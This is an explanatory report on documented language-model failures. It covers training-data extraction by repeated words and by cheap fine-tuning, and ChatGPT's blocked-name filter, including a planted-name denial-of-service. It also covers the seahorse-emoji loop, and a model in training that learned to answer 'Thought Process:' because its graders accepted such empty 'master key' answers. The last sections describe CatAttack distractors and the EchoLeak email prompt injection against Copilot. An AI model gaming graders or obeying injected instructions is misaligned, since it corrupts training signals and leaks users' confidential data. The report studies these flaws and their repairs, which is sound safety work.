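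The 2025 paper shows more directly that the memorised text was still in the model. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. For about $3, Nasr and colleagues used this service to undo much of GPT-3.5's chat training. They then gave the model the openings of passages that the repeated-word method had revealed, excluding those used in the fine-tuning, and it correctly produced the next 50 tokens for over 75% of them. Fine-tuning also worked on GPT-4, where the repeated-word method had failed. They wrote that OpenAI had patched their original method but that "the general problem of divergence" remained, and that fine-tuning would be harder to block without significant changes to the service.

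Ordinary testing would probably have missed ChatGPT's memorization of training data. The usual test gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues correctly. When the researchers ran this test in 2023 on 1,000 training passages that ChatGPT itself had produced, it completed 3.5% of them, while GPT-3.5 Instruct completed 75%. The researchers concluded that developers should test the model before alignment, the aligned model and the finished product, because a good result on one does not rule out a problem in another.

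### Why repetition derails a model

Nasr and colleagues suspected, but did not establish, that a long repetition acts like the special token that separates documents during training. The model learns to ignore everything before that token, so a long repetition might make it disregard the conversation and start writing a new document. In LLaMA, an open model, they found that the internal state of a repeated token became more like that of the token marking the start of a text.

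Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out much of the mechanism in open models. A model processes each token by mixing in information from the tokens before it, a step called attention:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each v is the information that one token passes on, and the weights a add up to 1. The first token of a text can attend only to itself. In Llama 2, the first layer uses this fact to recognise the token, and one or two neurons in the next layer then give it very large internal values. Later layers direct much of their attention to it, which seems to help the model write fluently. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

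If the tokens are all the same word, every v is identical, and because the weights add up to 1, the output is v, exactly as it would be for a single token. Text before the repetition has less effect as the word repeats. If the model spreads its attention evenly, five preceding tokens contribute half of the mix when the word has appeared five times, but only 1% after 495 times. The first layer then processes the repeated word like the first token of a text, and the same neurons turn its copies into attention sinks.

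To test this, Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons, and the abnormally large values shrank. They also wrote a patch that stops any token after the first from becoming a sink. In their examples, the patched model kept repeating the word as asked. On five standard benchmarks, the scores of three patched models changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. A filter on repeated words would be less thorough than the patch, because some combinations of different tokens also produce sinks. Such combinations may explain why certain phrases worked for Dropbox, although Yona and colleagues did not study OpenAI's models.

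The researchers could not explain why a model in this state should recite training data. Their clearest example of a leak, from Pythia, is a paraphrase of a web page about 3D printing, so it would fail the 50-token test. Not every repeated word creates a sink, either. The patch therefore addresses divergence, one of the two vulnerabilities, and leaves the memorised text in the weights.

### Later models

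Other models diverge too, but they rarely leak as much as ChatGPT did. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of the 3,750 outputs that Nasr and colleagues collected for their 2025 paper, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent outputs were memorised, and these came from 23 documents. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash still diverged when the request got past its filters, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. The study did not check the output for training data. OpenAI's repair seems to have held against the original request, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one test of a small model.

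Memorisation itself has certainly not gone away. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models from 2025 on books. These are the shares of the first *Harry Potter* novel that they recovered nearly word for word, counting only long passages:

| Model | Share recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
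| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and also waited 90 days. All but xAI acknowledged the report. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, though the researchers do not say their report was the reason. Their method still worked on some of the systems when the period ended on 9 December. They published in January.

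Whether a company has blocked an exploit or removed the vulnerability may matter under copyright law. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling against OpenAI, under appeal when they wrote, which found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. If the ruling stands, filtering the model's output would not be enough, because the copy would still be in the weights.

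## Failures found by users: blocked names and the seahorse emoji

Several people saw ChatGPT break down over repeated words before Nasr and colleagues recognised the output as training data. Ordinary users also found two failures that became much better known. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write "David Mayer" or one of a few other names. In 2025, ChatGPT and some other chatbots answered questions about a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, with long runs of wrong emojis and corrections. Harmless requests triggered both failures, but the first came from software around the model and the second from the model itself.

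### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Reddit users were asking about David Mayer by 26 November 2024, according to Benj Edwards's Ars Technica article, *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*. The name made ChatGPT reply "I'm unable to produce a response" and end the chat. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reported that the investor Justine Moore had found at least six more names, though press lists usually had six in all, these three plus Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

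Users tried many ways around the block, and their results helped to locate it.

| What users tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking about "David de Rothschild", who some thought was the David Mayer in question | Normal answer |
| Writing the name in base64, a code that represents text with other characters | ChatGPT understood it |
| Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left | Error |
| Changing their profile name to David Mayer and asking ChatGPT to recite it | Failed |
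| Using the names through the API | No error |

ZME Science reported that ChatGPT discussed David de Rothschild freely and crashed only when it began to type "David Mayer". A model that had learned to avoid him would presumably do so however his name was written. In *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user took the base64 result as evidence of a filter in the application. In the reversed-name test, the prompt did not contain "David Mayer", and the error came when ChatGPT had to write the name forwards. A filter that searched only the user's message for that string would have let the prompt through.

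All this suggests an output filter that looks for exact strings. 404 Media found that typing a name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. There may also have been an input filter, or ChatGPT may have repeated the name in its reply and triggered the output filter.

The API result supports the same explanation. In the copy of his article held by the AI Incident Database, Edwards reports that the names caused no trouble in the API or in the Playground, OpenAI's test site for developers. He attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule in the software that stops a reply before it reaches the user. The chatbot couldn't explain the errors. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, it said it had no restrictions on specific names outside certain privacy and copyright cases. If the filter sat outside the model, the model had no information about it.

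### Why OpenAI blocked them

OpenAI said that a glitch had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT's 'David Mayer' Glitch Resolved, But Broader Questions Persist*. By early December ChatGPT could write the name again, though MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's ChatGPT patches issue that mistakenly censors "David Mayer" name* reported that the cause was still unclear. The other five names still produced errors. OpenAI's explanation covers the mistaken flagging of one name, but not why a list of flagged names exists.

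The best-documented case is Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT invented lurid claims in March 2023. Hood settled with OpenAI out of court, according to Willison, a blogger who summarised Edwards's article. Edwards dates the filter to April 2023, after that settlement. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, citing a made-up *Washington Post* article as its source. But TechSpot reported that Turley said he had never threatened to sue and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

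Another of the men had asked OpenAI to delete information about him, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* concluded that OpenAI had responded by blocking his name. Nobody has a good explanation for why Faber's and Zittrain's names were blocked. The *New York Times* copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cites Zittrain's work, but TechSpot noted that the names of other authors cited in the suit did not make ChatGPT fail.

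Techdirt accused Edwards of falsely claiming to know why OpenAI blocked the names. Edwards replied in the comments that the cause was known, since OpenAI had put them in a hard-coded filter. The disagreement was partly between two different questions, how the names were blocked and why OpenAI chose them. The evidence for a filter is strong, but the reasons for most of the entries are guesswork.

Techdirt wrote that such blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but that they are neither sustainable nor sensible. They also don't correct the false claims. A model that had learned to associate Hood with a crime could still repeat the claim through the API, where the filter did not operate.

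### How a planted name stops ChatGPT from reading a document

Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that someone else could trigger the filter in a user's chat. He put "David Mayer" in faint, barely legible type inside an image of a mathematical equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A user who uploaded the image for help with the equation would see an error without knowing the cause.

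This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable. Someone who doesn't want ChatGPT to summarise a web page or other document can also use it, by putting a blocked name where a summary is likely to repeat it. When the name appears in the model's reply, the filter ends the chat. The attacker doesn't need access to ChatGPT. A defence that looks for injected instructions might miss the attack, because the text doesn't need to contain any.

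A page can have the same effect by accident, because many people are called David Mayer and a filter that matches strings can't tell them apart. A teacher who pastes in a class list that includes a blocked name gets the same error as someone looking for gossip, which is a false positive. The filter also produces false negatives, because people can refer to a blocked person by a code or a different form of the name. Taking one name off the list stops attacks that use that name, but the next attacker can use any other name publicly known to be on it.

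### An emoji that many people remember

Many people are sure they once had a seahorse emoji on their phones, but Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has never included one. Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), the best-known analysis of the chatbots' failure, reports that a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's analysis.

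Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* traces the first complaints about chatbots' answers to this question to Reddit and X in October 2024. A post on X about GPT-5 on 6 September 2025 drew much wider attention. In one reply that Artificial Analysis stored in late 2025, the chatbot outputs a kangaroo, a horse, a tropical fish, a jellyfish and a shark. Its "final answer" is U+1F9AB, the character code for the beaver.

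Vogel suggests two reasons why models claim that the seahorse emoji exists. Many people in the training data may say that it does, or the models may generalise from the many other sea animals that have emojis, as people seem to do.

### A state with no matching token

Neither reason explains why a model that gives a wrong answer then keeps correcting itself. Vogel's account of that begins with the last step of the calculation. The model's layers turn the conversation so far into a list of numbers, its internal state. The output layer holds another list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the state with each of these lists, number by number, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities:

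p(token) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

To produce "hello", the layers have to build a state that resembles the list for "hello". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang, who says that for a seahorse emoji the layers build a state that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". The same method works for a horse emoji because the vocabulary can express the result.

In this invented example, the three numbers stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and the internal state is (2.2, 2, 3).

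| Token | Its numbers | Score | Probability | Probability if a seahorse emoji existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 5.2 | 46% | 10% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 5.0 | 37% | 9% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 4.2 | 17% | 4% |
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 7.2 | – | 77% |

The probabilities must add up to 100% even when no option fits, so the calculation still produces a most likely choice, which here is the fish emoji. The seahorse case is roughly the opposite of a glitch token, which has an entry in the vocabulary but which the model has learned almost nothing about.

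The fish then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token. Because a fish now appears where the text introduced a seahorse, a correction is a likely continuation. Know Your Meme quotes a user named van der Meulen, who points out that training data contains many statements followed by corrections. But "that was a fish" corrects only the choice of emoji. The text still contains the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, so the model tries again and has the same problem.

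### Reading the layers

The main evidence for this account comes from a technique called the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) gives the formula:

p(token at layer ℓ) = softmax(O h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the internal state after layer ℓ, O is the output layer's table of numbers, and softmax is the conversion from scores to probabilities given above. The lens applies the model's last step early to show which token would be most probable if the calculation ended at that layer. In *The Model Has No Seahorse*, Spicker (2026) summarises Vogel's finding that the late layers contained something that functioned like "seahorse + emoji", which the output step then replaced with the nearest available emoji.

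The lens can rank only single tokens in the model's vocabulary. It can show "horse" or an emoji near the top of the list, but never "seahorse emoji", so the analyst has to infer that combination from several tokens. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* notes that the technique suits single tokens, and it usually uses words short enough for one token to identify. Tokenizers often split an emoji into several tokens. Describing a state as having one nearest match is therefore a simplification.

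A logit lens readout also doesn't prove that later layers use what it shows. For repeated words, Yona and colleagues tested for a causal role by switching off the neurons they suspected and observing what changed. The logit lens requires a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. Applying the result to those models assumes they work like the open ones.

The account also can't explain why some chatbots answered correctly. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported that GPT-5 failed, while Gemini and Meta AI correctly said there was no such emoji. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* likewise reported that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4 failed, while Google's AI Mode answered correctly. None of these systems can have a token for a character that doesn't exist, so the missing token can't be a sufficient cause.

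Spicker argues that more factual training data won't help, because the fault is in the output step. This seems too strong, since a model that has learned there is no seahorse emoji can answer "no" without trying to produce one. The missing token causes trouble only after the model has made an ordinary factual mistake.

### Repairs

The public learned of both failures from social media and the press, without an advisory or an agreed publication date. The name "David Mayer" worked again about a week after the Reddit posts. If a list entry caused the failure, OpenAI only had to delete that entry.

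The seahorse failure had no such quick fix, and its repair is harder to confirm because answers vary. Opper asked four GPT-5 models to type the emoji and then answer "yes" if they had done so. Two answered "yes" and two "no". GPT-5 itself appeared twice, printing a unicorn and answering "yes" the first time, and answering "no" the second. GPT-5 Nano answered "yes" after giving a code that belongs to an arrow. One run per model is too few to show how often each fails. More runs would have cost little, since SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, which appeared within days of the September post, made 360 queries for 61 cents.

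There is little evidence about models released in 2026. In March, Spicker still expected any major chatbot to get the emoji wrong, but the models he names include GPT-4o and Llama 3, both from 2024. A correct answer would now be hard to interpret. Heise noticed that Gemini and Meta AI also knew about the blog post on the failure, so they may have learned this one answer from the publicity. A better test would ask for another plausible emoji that doesn't exist and that nobody has written about.

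Sephton (2026) announced in July, in *Long time no sea*, that he had found a seahorse after all, among characters older than those in the early phone sets. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)*, it appears in the manual for a 1988 Toshiba word processor and is almost certainly not the one people remember. A chatbot is still right to say that Unicode has no seahorse emoji, but wrong if it says that no device ever had one.

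### What users notice and what they miss

Users test the finished product, while many researchers use the API because it is easier to automate. Researchers who sent the blocked names through the API would have found nothing wrong. Users also try things that a tester might not think of, such as changing their profile name. Both failures were easy to recognise and repeat, and a screenshot was enough to interest other people.

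Failures that don't interrupt a response attract less attention. If ChatGPT had left out David Mayer's name and finished its answer, few people would have noticed. Users are also unlikely to enter a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes" by chance. Even large collections of user complaints are biased towards failures that people find interesting. Li and colleagues gathered top-ranking Reddit posts and their comments, so a failure that one person reported and nobody upvoted was unlikely to appear in their data.

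User reports rarely record how many times people tried a prompt or which model version they used. Spicker describes a Reddit thread titled "it's just the seahorse emoji all over again", in which users said chatbots mishandled the rare word "ununderstandable". He found the pattern plausible but couldn't verify every report. Users are even worse at finding causes. 404 Media counted five threads about David Mayer on Reddit's conspiracy forum.

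A developer can investigate causes with data that users never see. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that both users and OpenAI staff noticed ChatGPT repeatedly mentioning goblins, without any particular trigger. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. An optional "nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward that tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the habit had spread beyond the nerdy personality. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, so it instructed the model in its coding app not to talk about goblins unless they were relevant.

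## Automated graders and reasoning models misled by irrelevant text

ChatGPT's goblin habit came from a training reward that favoured certain words. Developers often use a second language model to decide which answers to reward. In 2025, researchers found that many of these graders would mark a colon, or the single word "Solution", as a correct answer to a maths problem. The same year, another team reported that adding an unrelated sentence to a maths problem could make a model get it wrong.

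### Why language models grade answers

A simple program can check whether an answer matches "4000", but it has more trouble if the reference answer is "3x/2" and the student writes "1.5x", or if the answer is a paragraph of text. People can mark such answers, but this takes time and money. Language models mark them fairly well. On VerifyBench, a collection of answers with human-checked marks, GPT-4o gives the right mark 94% of the time, compared with 67% for math-verify, a rule-based program.

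Developers use model graders to score models on benchmarks and to train them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model being trained answers a question, and the grader compares that answer with a reference answer and outputs YES or NO. The reward is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely, so the model can learn to give answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

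### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) found the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the grader. During training, the smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else. The remaining answers were similar opening lines, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader marked about 90% of these answers correct.

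### When an empty answer earns more than an attempt

Suppose the model solves a share s of the questions when it tries, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong attempts. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented. The average reward for trying is

reward for an attempt = 0.95 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s)

The average reward for writing only "Solution" is f, the grader's false positive rate on that word, meaning how often the grader marks this worthless answer correct.

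| Questions | Solved when the model tries | Reward for an attempt | Reward for "Solution" if f = 60% | Reward for "Solution" if f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 5% | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

When the grader's false positive rate is 60%, the easy questions are the only ones where the model gets more reward by trying than by giving up. At 10%, this is also true of the medium questions, but the model still gets more reward by giving up on the hard ones. In the collapsed run, the grader accepted about 90% of the empty answers, so honest attempts would have needed an average reward above 0.9 to do better than empty ones.

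The arithmetic also suggests why a collapse can be sudden. If the model can either try or write an empty answer, and does the latter with probability p, a basic training method pushes it towards empty answers with a strength proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (f − reward for an attempt)

For the medium questions with f at 60%, this is 0.003 when p is 1% and 0.075, or 25 times as much, when p is 50%. The habit therefore grows slowly while it is rare and quickly once it is common. It can't start if the model never writes an empty answer, but if the model's solutions normally begin with "Let's solve this problem step by step", it only has to stop early occasionally for the habit to start.

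### Ten empty answers

To see whether other graders had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues submitted each of ten texts, which they call "master keys", as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five collections. The texts were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, three English opening phrases, and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each grader, the table gives the percentage of these answers marked correct, averaged over the ten texts, and the highest percentage for any one text on any one collection.

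| Grader | Mixed subjects | Natural­Reasoning | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder) | AIME (olympiad level) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
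| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |

All of these are general-purpose models except General-Verifier, which other researchers trained specifically to grade. The general-purpose models were instructed to answer NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87% of the AIME problems, though its averages look respectable.

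The same text could fool a grader on one set of questions but not on another. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems and to none of the mixed-subject questions. With GPT-4o as the grader, a model that answered every GSM8K question with a blank space would have scored 36%.

Ordinary checks on real answers wouldn't have revealed these failures. On those answers, Qwen2.5 72B agreed closely with human markers, scoring 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

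Blocking the ten texts wouldn't solve the problem, because more are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short sentences and words for those with embeddings close to the three English phrases. They tried six of the closest matches on GPT-4o, and all six fooled it at least some of the time. The most successful was a slight rewording of "Let's solve this problem step by step", which GPT-4o accepted for half of the GSM8K questions.

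The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes related failures in graders that decide whether a text is harmful. Extra characters inside a word can hide harmful content from these graders, much as altered spellings hid insults from Perspective. A cheerful emoji used this way also makes the grader more likely to judge the text harmless.

### Why a grader accepts nothing

Larger graders weren't safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers, but its marks on real answers were close to random. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had few false positives and marked well, but the false positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

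Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves, compare their own solution with the reference answer, and reply YES because those two match. They had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. If they are right, hiding the question from the grader should help. They tried that, and separately asked the grader to reason step by step, taking the majority of five verdicts. These are the average false positive rates for Qwen2.5 72B:

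| Questions | Standard prompt | Question hidden | Reasoning and majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |

Hiding the question from the grader nearly eliminated the failure in maths, which fits the explanation, but it made little difference on NaturalReasoning, so something else must contribute there. This fix also suits maths best because open-ended answers are hard to mark without the question. Having the grader reason step by step was an unreliable fix, and on the 7-billion-parameter version it raised the overall false positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

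### Retraining a grader on the failure

For a more general repair, the researchers started with a public set of 160,000 marked answers. They took 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, for example "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, made sure none of the ten test texts was among them, and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the combined set.

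Other researchers had already trained the same model on the original 160,000 answers, which shows how much the extra fragments contributed.

| | Before grader training | Trained on 160,000 answers | Trained with 20,000 fragments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average false positive rate | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Worst case | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 89.1% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 80.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% |
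| Agreement with human markers (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Most of the drop in the average false positive rate came before the fragments were added, though part of it may be due to a different prompt. Adding the fragments then removed most of the remaining false positives. It lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on VerifyBench and raised it by nearly two points on the harder version, so there is no sign that the grader simply learned to answer NO more often. A 32-billion-parameter version trained in the same way had an average false positive rate of 0.8% and higher accuracy on both benchmarks.

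Only people who can train their own grader can use this repair. It is also less certain to work when the grader is used to train another model. The tests used a fixed list of empty answers, but a model in training keeps producing new ones, and each success makes the next more likely. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, might also fool a grader, and they leave these to future research.

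A minimum length might not have prevented the collapse. It would have stopped "Thought Process:", but longer empty text could have taken its place. Zhao and colleagues cite some support from concurrent work by Huang and others, who fooled smaller graders on maths problems with empty symbols and nonsense. There is less evidence that a grader's weakness can ruin a training run, since Zhao and colleagues describe only one collapse in detail.

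### CatAttack: searching on a cheaper model

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so a black-box search, which may need thousands of queries, is slow and expensive. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for attacks on DeepSeek R1 by using a proxy, DeepSeek V3, which is a cheaper and weaker model from the same company. They named the method CatAttack.

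The search repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4o adds some text before or after a maths problem. It then criticises its own version and corrects it if the problem itself has changed.
2. DeepSeek V3 solves the altered problem.
3. Another model compares the result with the known answer.
4. If V3 was right, GPT-4o sees the failed attempt and tries again, up to 20 times.

The researchers tried the successful alterations on R1, then checked by hand the ones that seemed to work. They judged whether each altered problem kept its original meaning, solved it themselves, and compared their solution with R1's. The last two numbers below are calculated from the percentages they report.

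| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 2,000 |
| V3 solved the original | 1,618 |
| V3 failed on an altered version | 574 |
| R1 also failed on it | 114 |
| The altered version still had the same meaning | About 68 |
| R1's answer was really wrong | About 55 |

The check ruled out about half of R1's apparent failures. In most of those cases, the added text had changed the problem, for example by introducing a number that seemed to belong to it, so a different answer could be right.

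The 574 failures of V3 should also be read with caution, because the search stops at the first wrong answer. A model that makes random mistakes on 2% of attempts would fail at least once in 20 attempts on 33% of the problems, whatever the added text, and the search succeeded on 35%. A trigger has to keep working on other problems, which the researchers tested next.

### How much the triggers did

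The researchers picked three additions that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each to 225 new problems and ran R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs six times on every version.

With the three triggers combined, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the smaller model's rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. The abstract calls this an increase of more than 300%, but the rates roughly tripled, which is an increase of about 200%.

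A more serious weakness of the combined figure is that it counts a failure when any of the three triggers leads to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to go wrong. Even without a trigger, a model with a constant 1.5% chance of error would fail at least once in three attempts 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. If the baselines are error rates for single attempts, as the paper's description suggests, chance could account for nearly all of the tripling.

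The results for single triggers avoid this problem. Each number is the error rate with the trigger divided by the error rate without it.

| Model | Savings advice | Cat remark | "Around 175?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Smaller model | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The paper labels these columns only as triggers 1, 2 and 3. If they follow the order in which the paper introduces the triggers, the cat remark had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The other two triggers apparently did some harm to R1, but 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four, so a few unusual problems could change the ratios considerably.

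"Around 175?" isn't really irrelevant, either, since a student might take such a question as a hint from the teacher. In one example, R1 correctly gave the side of a triangle as 61. With the question added, its working reached a contradiction, referred to the suggestion of about 175, and ended with 175 as the answer. In another of the paper's examples, about two men's weights, R1's or V3's answer is listed as changing from 171.43 to 160. The correct answer is 160, so either the two answers are listed in the wrong order or the trigger helped.

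### Longer answers

Even when the answer stays correct, a trigger can make the model write more, which costs time and money. In the triangle example, R1's response grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. Rajeev and colleagues measured how often the response to an altered problem exceeded a multiple of the original length:

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
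| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Smaller model trained on R1 | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

These figures have no comparable baseline. A reasoning model's responses to the same problem vary in length from run to run, and the table doesn't show how often a second response to the unaltered problem would also have been 1.5 times as long as the first.

### Later tests, and whether the developers knew

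Rajeev and colleagues revised their paper in July 2025. *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, describes a larger test with 1,000 problems from GSM8K and more models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. Some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. The larger sample partly addresses the objection to the first version, but the percentage means little without the baseline error rate, since a rise from 0.5% to 4% is also a 700% increase.

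The team also tried two repairs. Telling the model to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors without eliminating them. Fine-tuning made some models more robust, but they still failed on triggers they hadn't seen in training. Retraining worked better for Zhao and colleagues' grader, perhaps because it's easier to learn that an answer with no content is always wrong than to learn which extra sentences in a maths problem matter.

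Neither the March version of *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* nor *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* mentions notifying the models' developers. Zhao and colleagues discuss responsible disclosure in their ethics statement, but there they argue that publishing the weakness along with a fix is worth the risk of misuse. The company Promptfoo lists CatAttack in its catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities without a severity rating, and notes that nobody has independently verified the findings.

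No 2026 study appears to have replicated either result on current models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* restates the findings about empty answers but doesn't retest them, and the newest grader Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025. Their test would be easy to repeat, because the ten texts and the questions are public and every answer is known in advance to be wrong.

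## EchoLeak: a prompt injection handled as a software vulnerability

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft's AI assistant leak a company's confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it and published it as CVE-2025-32711, so the case shows how well the system for ordinary software vulnerabilities handles a failure that depends on a language model.

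EchoLeak is a prompt injection because the email contained instructions that the model followed. An injected instruction gives the model a different task, whereas the remark about sleeping cats could at most distract a model from its maths problem.

### Why an assistant can't tell whose instructions it is reading

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's work. When an employee asks, "What's new on the Lisbon project?", software first searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages. It then joins those passages, Microsoft's own instructions and the question into one text, which the tokenizer turns into a single sequence of numbers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search may return an email from a stranger if it seems relevant to the question.

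Nothing in the sequence reliably marks who wrote which part. Developers can label the email, but the labels are also tokens, and the model has only learned to take them into account. No separate mechanism forces it to obey them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) compares this with attacks on databases, where a program can check that an input has the expected form before using it, but an email has no fixed form to check.

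Ignoring every instruction in an email wouldn't work either, because work email is full of requests that people want an assistant to tell them about, such as a colleague needing the figures by Friday. The assistant has to understand these requests without carrying out all of them.

The attacker's text therefore reaches the model through the search, without the employee typing it. EchoLeak's finders called the attack "zero-click" for this reason, although someone still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

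### What could leak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account. The attack could leak anything in the text Copilot was working from, but not the whole mailbox at once. That text included the earlier conversation, any emails, documents or Teams messages the search had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker had no access to Copilot and needed only the victim's email address.

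Ravia calls this a "scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted outsider makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He wants a narrower term than "prompt injection" because narrow terms help people build specific defences. He points out that programmers developed a very effective protection against one kind of memory error after giving that error its own name.

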